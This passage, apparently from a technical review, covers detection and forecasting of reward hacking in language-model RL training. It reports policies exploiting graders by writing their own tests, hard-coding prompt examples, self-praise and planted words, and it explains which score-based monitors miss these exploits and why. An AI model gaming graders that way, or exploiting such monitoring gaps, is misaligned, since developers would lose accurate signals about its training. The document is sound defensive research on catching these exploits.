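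rlwatch's variance rule has the same problem. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the bonus can at most double the variance, so the warning at three times the baseline never fires. With a standard deviation of 0.125, it fires at an exploit share of 14.6%, just before the 16% to 24% that Wang, Hao and colleagues require for onset. These figures, like the growth calculations, are not published results.

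CHERRL also makes one test unrealistically easy. Clean scores stop at 1, so under the published formula only an output with the bonus can score higher, and counting scores above 1 would detect the exploit with no false alarms. A real judge's biased scores stay within its scale, so exploits get the maximum score alongside good answers. A fair trial of score tests on these runs would therefore cap the training scores at 1 first.

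A larger bonus makes the cluster easier to see, but it also brings the onset forward, which leaves less time for a warning. In the HealthBench run with planted words, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

### Finding the onset in a training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a different kind of detector, an agent built on a language model. It reads the prompts, outputs and training scores from the log but has no access to the clean scores or the planted feature. The agent compares early and late outputs, proposes an exploit, measures how often it occurs at steps in between, and narrows down when the exploit began.

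The better of two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the format run, where its estimate of step 383 still fell within the range of candidate onsets. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs missed by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model.

These errors do not measure warning time, because the agent worked on finished logs. Its estimate of step 454 for the HealthBench self-praise run is six steps before the reference onset, but the agent could use outputs from much later steps. It might have found nothing if it had seen only the log up to step 454. Repeating the analysis during training would be affordable, since one pass over a log cost about five cents, but no one has yet measured how accurate the agent is on partial logs.

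The simple monitor in the table looked at three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It raised no alarm in three runs and missed the onset by an average of 72 steps in the others. A second version, which also received the outputs' scores, failed in the same three runs and missed the onset by an average of 100 steps in the others. This is weak evidence against score tests, because three scores per step reveal almost nothing about the shape of a distribution.

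Two of the simple monitor's alarms came before onset, one of them by 146 steps. The 146-step lead could be a real early sign or a false alarm. Results varied widely across repeated trials, which makes a false alarm more likely.

### Coding runs in which exploits score the same as correct answers

Deng and colleagues use the strictest definition of onset, the point at which at least half of the outputs contain exploits. They trained two Qwen3 models over 325 runs, on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In most runs, the policy could write its own test function, and the grader accepted code that passed it. In the others, the grader checked code only against the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy could hard-code those answers.

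The reward was 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for code that passed either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check, so a correct solution and a successful exploit both scored 3.5. If 100 of 256 outputs score 3.5, all 100 could be correct, or 60 could be correct and 40 could be exploits. The list of scores is the same in both cases, so no test based only on scores can distinguish them, however many outputs it uses.

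The labels also don't match the scores exactly. With the first loophole, code counted as an exploit if it contained a misleading test function, even if the exploit failed or the solution was correct. Deng and colleagues' onset therefore marks when a behavior becomes common, and undeserved rewards may become common at a different time.

SimHack, the method from Deng and colleagues, makes its forecast before training starts. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that the policy will produce a correct answer, an exploit or something else, and it estimates from earlier runs how each sampled output changes those probabilities. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated eight training recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, varying settings such as prompt order, learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt.

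SimHack's forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps for a median onset at step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across recipes was 0.85, so the simulator was good at predicting which recipes would lead to hacking sooner.

Onset varied considerably between runs with the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same recipe, the average error was 23.5%, and it reached 45% for the recipe that left the most easily exploited prompts until last. Both this method and SimHack had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a low learning rate, probably because most of those runs never reached onset, in which case the study records the last training step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for predictions from real runs.

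How often a policy exploits the grader before training isn't enough to predict when reward hacking will begin. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also studies how reward hacking develops during training. Deng and colleagues credit it with showing that the initial frequency helps predict onset, but in their own runs some policies with a higher initial frequency took longer to reach onset. Sampling more outputs per prompt could bring onset forward, probably because it made the policy more likely to discover the exploit. Starting with easy problems could also bring onset forward.

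A developer could use a forecast like this to decide when to read outputs more closely, but it requires earlier runs with labeled exploits, so it can't work for a loophole that nobody has noticed.

### Exploits too rare to appear in a batch

No score test can detect an exploit before the policy produces one. If each output is an exploit with probability ε, the chance that none of n independent outputs is an exploit is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

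1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Exploit share | At least one in 512 outputs | At least one in 8,192 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.029% | 14% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 56% |

If a share ε of outputs are exploits, a sample needs about 3/ε outputs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A batch of 512 outputs with no exploits therefore rules out only shares above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

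A batch is less likely to contain an exploit when exploits are concentrated on a few prompts. If 1% of prompts always lead to an exploit and the others never do, exploits make up 1% of outputs on average, but a batch of 32 prompts with 16 outputs each has only a 28% chance of containing one.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried to get below this limit in *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026). It used *importance sampling*, which estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common and correcting for the change. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that encourage an exploit, let the model finish, and weighted each successful exploit by

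probability of the opening words under the model / probability of those words under the process that generated them

Suppose the model would write a certain opening once in a million attempts and the other process writes it once in ten. The opening's weight is then 0.00001. If half of its continuations exploit the grader, each sample with this opening adds 0.000005 to the total, which is then divided by the number of all samples.

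The openings have to be ones the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI therefore trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then let the copy write reasoning and used the first words as openings. In the tests, GPT-OSS-20b learned from example solutions to exploit deliberately flawed graders on programming problems.

To check the estimates, the researchers also measured exploit rates directly from ordinary outputs:

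| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |

The first estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000. At checkpoint 76, the method gave a probability of 140%, which is impossible. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

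The formula is correct on average, but a few samples with enormous weights dominate that average, so an estimate that includes none of them is far too low. The weights have a heavy tail, like the rewards in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The openings were about cheating, which also made them a poor match for early exploits. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of real exploits contained no reasoning about exploiting anything and looked like accidents, which such openings do not lead to. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits lacked such reasoning.

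The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first two or three checkpoints to predict whether an exploit type would ever appear in more than 10% of outputs. With openings written by a copy of the model itself, the slope separated all six types that crossed this threshold from the ten cases that did not, an AUC of 1.00. With openings written by another language model, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. The average exploit rate passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, well after the checkpoints used for the prediction.

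EleutherAI cautions that the prediction was easier than it would be in practice. Most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, and only two came from the model that was learning exploits. That model also learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Building the copy requires examples of exploits, which a developer doesn't have when the flaw is unknown.

### Warning before quality falls

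Exploits can become dominant before or after quality starts to fall. Suppose ordinary outputs improve by g points of true quality per step, while an exploit lowers an output's quality by L points. Under logistic growth, the exploit share rises by rε(1 − ε) per step, so average quality starts to fall once

r × ε(1 − ε) × L > g

With g = 0.001, L = 0.5 and a growth rate of 0.1, average quality starts to fall when exploits reach about 2% of outputs. An alarm at 1% would come 46 steps before exploits make up half of the outputs, but only seven steps before quality starts to fall. At a growth rate of 0.02, quality starts to fall when exploits reach 11% of outputs. At 0.004, ordinary improvement always outweighs the damage from exploits, so average quality never falls.

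In the CHERRL runs, the final effect on quality also varied. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The run that exploited tone ended at 43.2 and the run that exploited planted words ended at 44.4, both slightly above the starting score. The run that exploited self-praise ended at 36.1.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* measures warning before a fall in quality. Its stress test rewrites an output in two ways and asks the judge to score the results. Five rewrites change the format but keep the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. Five others change the content or its wording but keep the format. The test then calculates

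G = drop from format changes / (drop from format changes + drop from content changes)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If changing the format lowers the score by 0.3 and changing the content lowers it by 0.1, G is 0.75. The test flags outputs with a G above 0.6.

The study combines this test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other flags correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. The headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% match the results for summarization scored by GPT-4 alone. Another table gives the combined detector a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% on all 1,200 labeled examples.

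The median warning was three checkpoints, with the middle half of cases between two and four. The warning period runs from the alarm to the point at which human raters prefer the model's answers less than 50% of the time. Each run had ten checkpoints, so three checkpoints are roughly 30% of training. This measure does not include the share of outputs that exploit the judge, so a policy could already be exploiting it in most outputs when the alarm occurs.

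It's also unclear how much of this warning comes from the stress test. In the two worked examples, the alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4 came from the correlation with human ratings, which fell from 0.84 to 0.61 by the end of one run. That signal requires new human ratings during training. The alarms conflict with the study's protocol, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during that period.

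The stress test is meant to detect exploits that depend on format. On its own, it detected only 12% to 18% of outputs with confident false claims, excessive agreement with the user or invented citations. Checking the correlation with human ratings detected 67% to 71% of these outputs.

In an earlier paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the same three researchers, Shihab, Akter and Sharma, measured delay from the onset of hacking. They used six detectors together on video games, simulated robots and other environments outside language models. The combined system raised its alarm 8.7 to 15.2 episodes after onset, depending on the experiment. For the same kind of environment, the later study reports a warning 2.1 checkpoints before quality fell. An alarm can therefore come after hacking starts but before quality falls.

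Two of the six detectors use the shape of the score distribution. One flags unusual combinations of features such as the variance, skewness and kurtosis of the rewards. The other flags scores more than three interquartile ranges above the third quartile. In the running example, that threshold is about 4.7. The calculated chance that at least one score in a batch exceeds it is 70% with a 1% exploit share and about 0.06% without exploits. This rule needs no reference scores, but it would often flag ordinary scores with a long upper tail. The reported delays are for all six detectors together, so they don't show how quickly either of these two responds.

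Other results on early detection don't report how many training steps of warning they gave. Miao, Ding and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training, but measured the benefit only in win rates. Abahana predicts exactly one checkpoint ahead.

### Calculated lead times for score tests

Nobody appears to have measured the lead time of a dip test, a mixture fit or a tail estimate in language-model training. For the running example, the growth formula gives a rough estimate instead. The next table applies the formula to the exploit share at which each test usually fires, with a growth rate of 0.1, as in the HealthBench run with planted words. It compares an onset at 20% of outputs, close to Wang, Hao and colleagues' definition, with Deng and colleagues' onset at 50%.

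| Test on each batch of 512 | Share at which it usually fires | Lead time before 20% | Lead time before 50% | False alarms in 1,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture fit chosen by BIC | 0.7% | 36 steps | 50 steps | About 5 |
| Seven or more scores above 3 | 2% | 25 steps | 39 steps | 0.01 |
| rlwatch's variance warning | 14.6% | 4 steps | 18 steps | Almost none |
| Dip test | 34% | 7 steps late | 7 steps | Almost none |

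At a growth rate of 0.02, every lead time and the dip test's delay are five times as long. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores and no honest improvement, both of which favor the first two tests. A CUSUM chart's theoretical detection delay, about two steps at a 1% share, would take up little of the available time.

The variance warning comes only four steps before an onset at 20%. Training may pass that point before someone can read outputs and decide whether to stop the run.

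CHERRL could be used to replace these calculations with measurements. Its code is public, and its runs record a training score for every output along with a reference onset. A researcher could cap the scores at 1, run each test at every step, and record when it first fires. The runs without a bonus would show how often the tests give false alarms. However, these runs and the six hacking runs all train the same small model.
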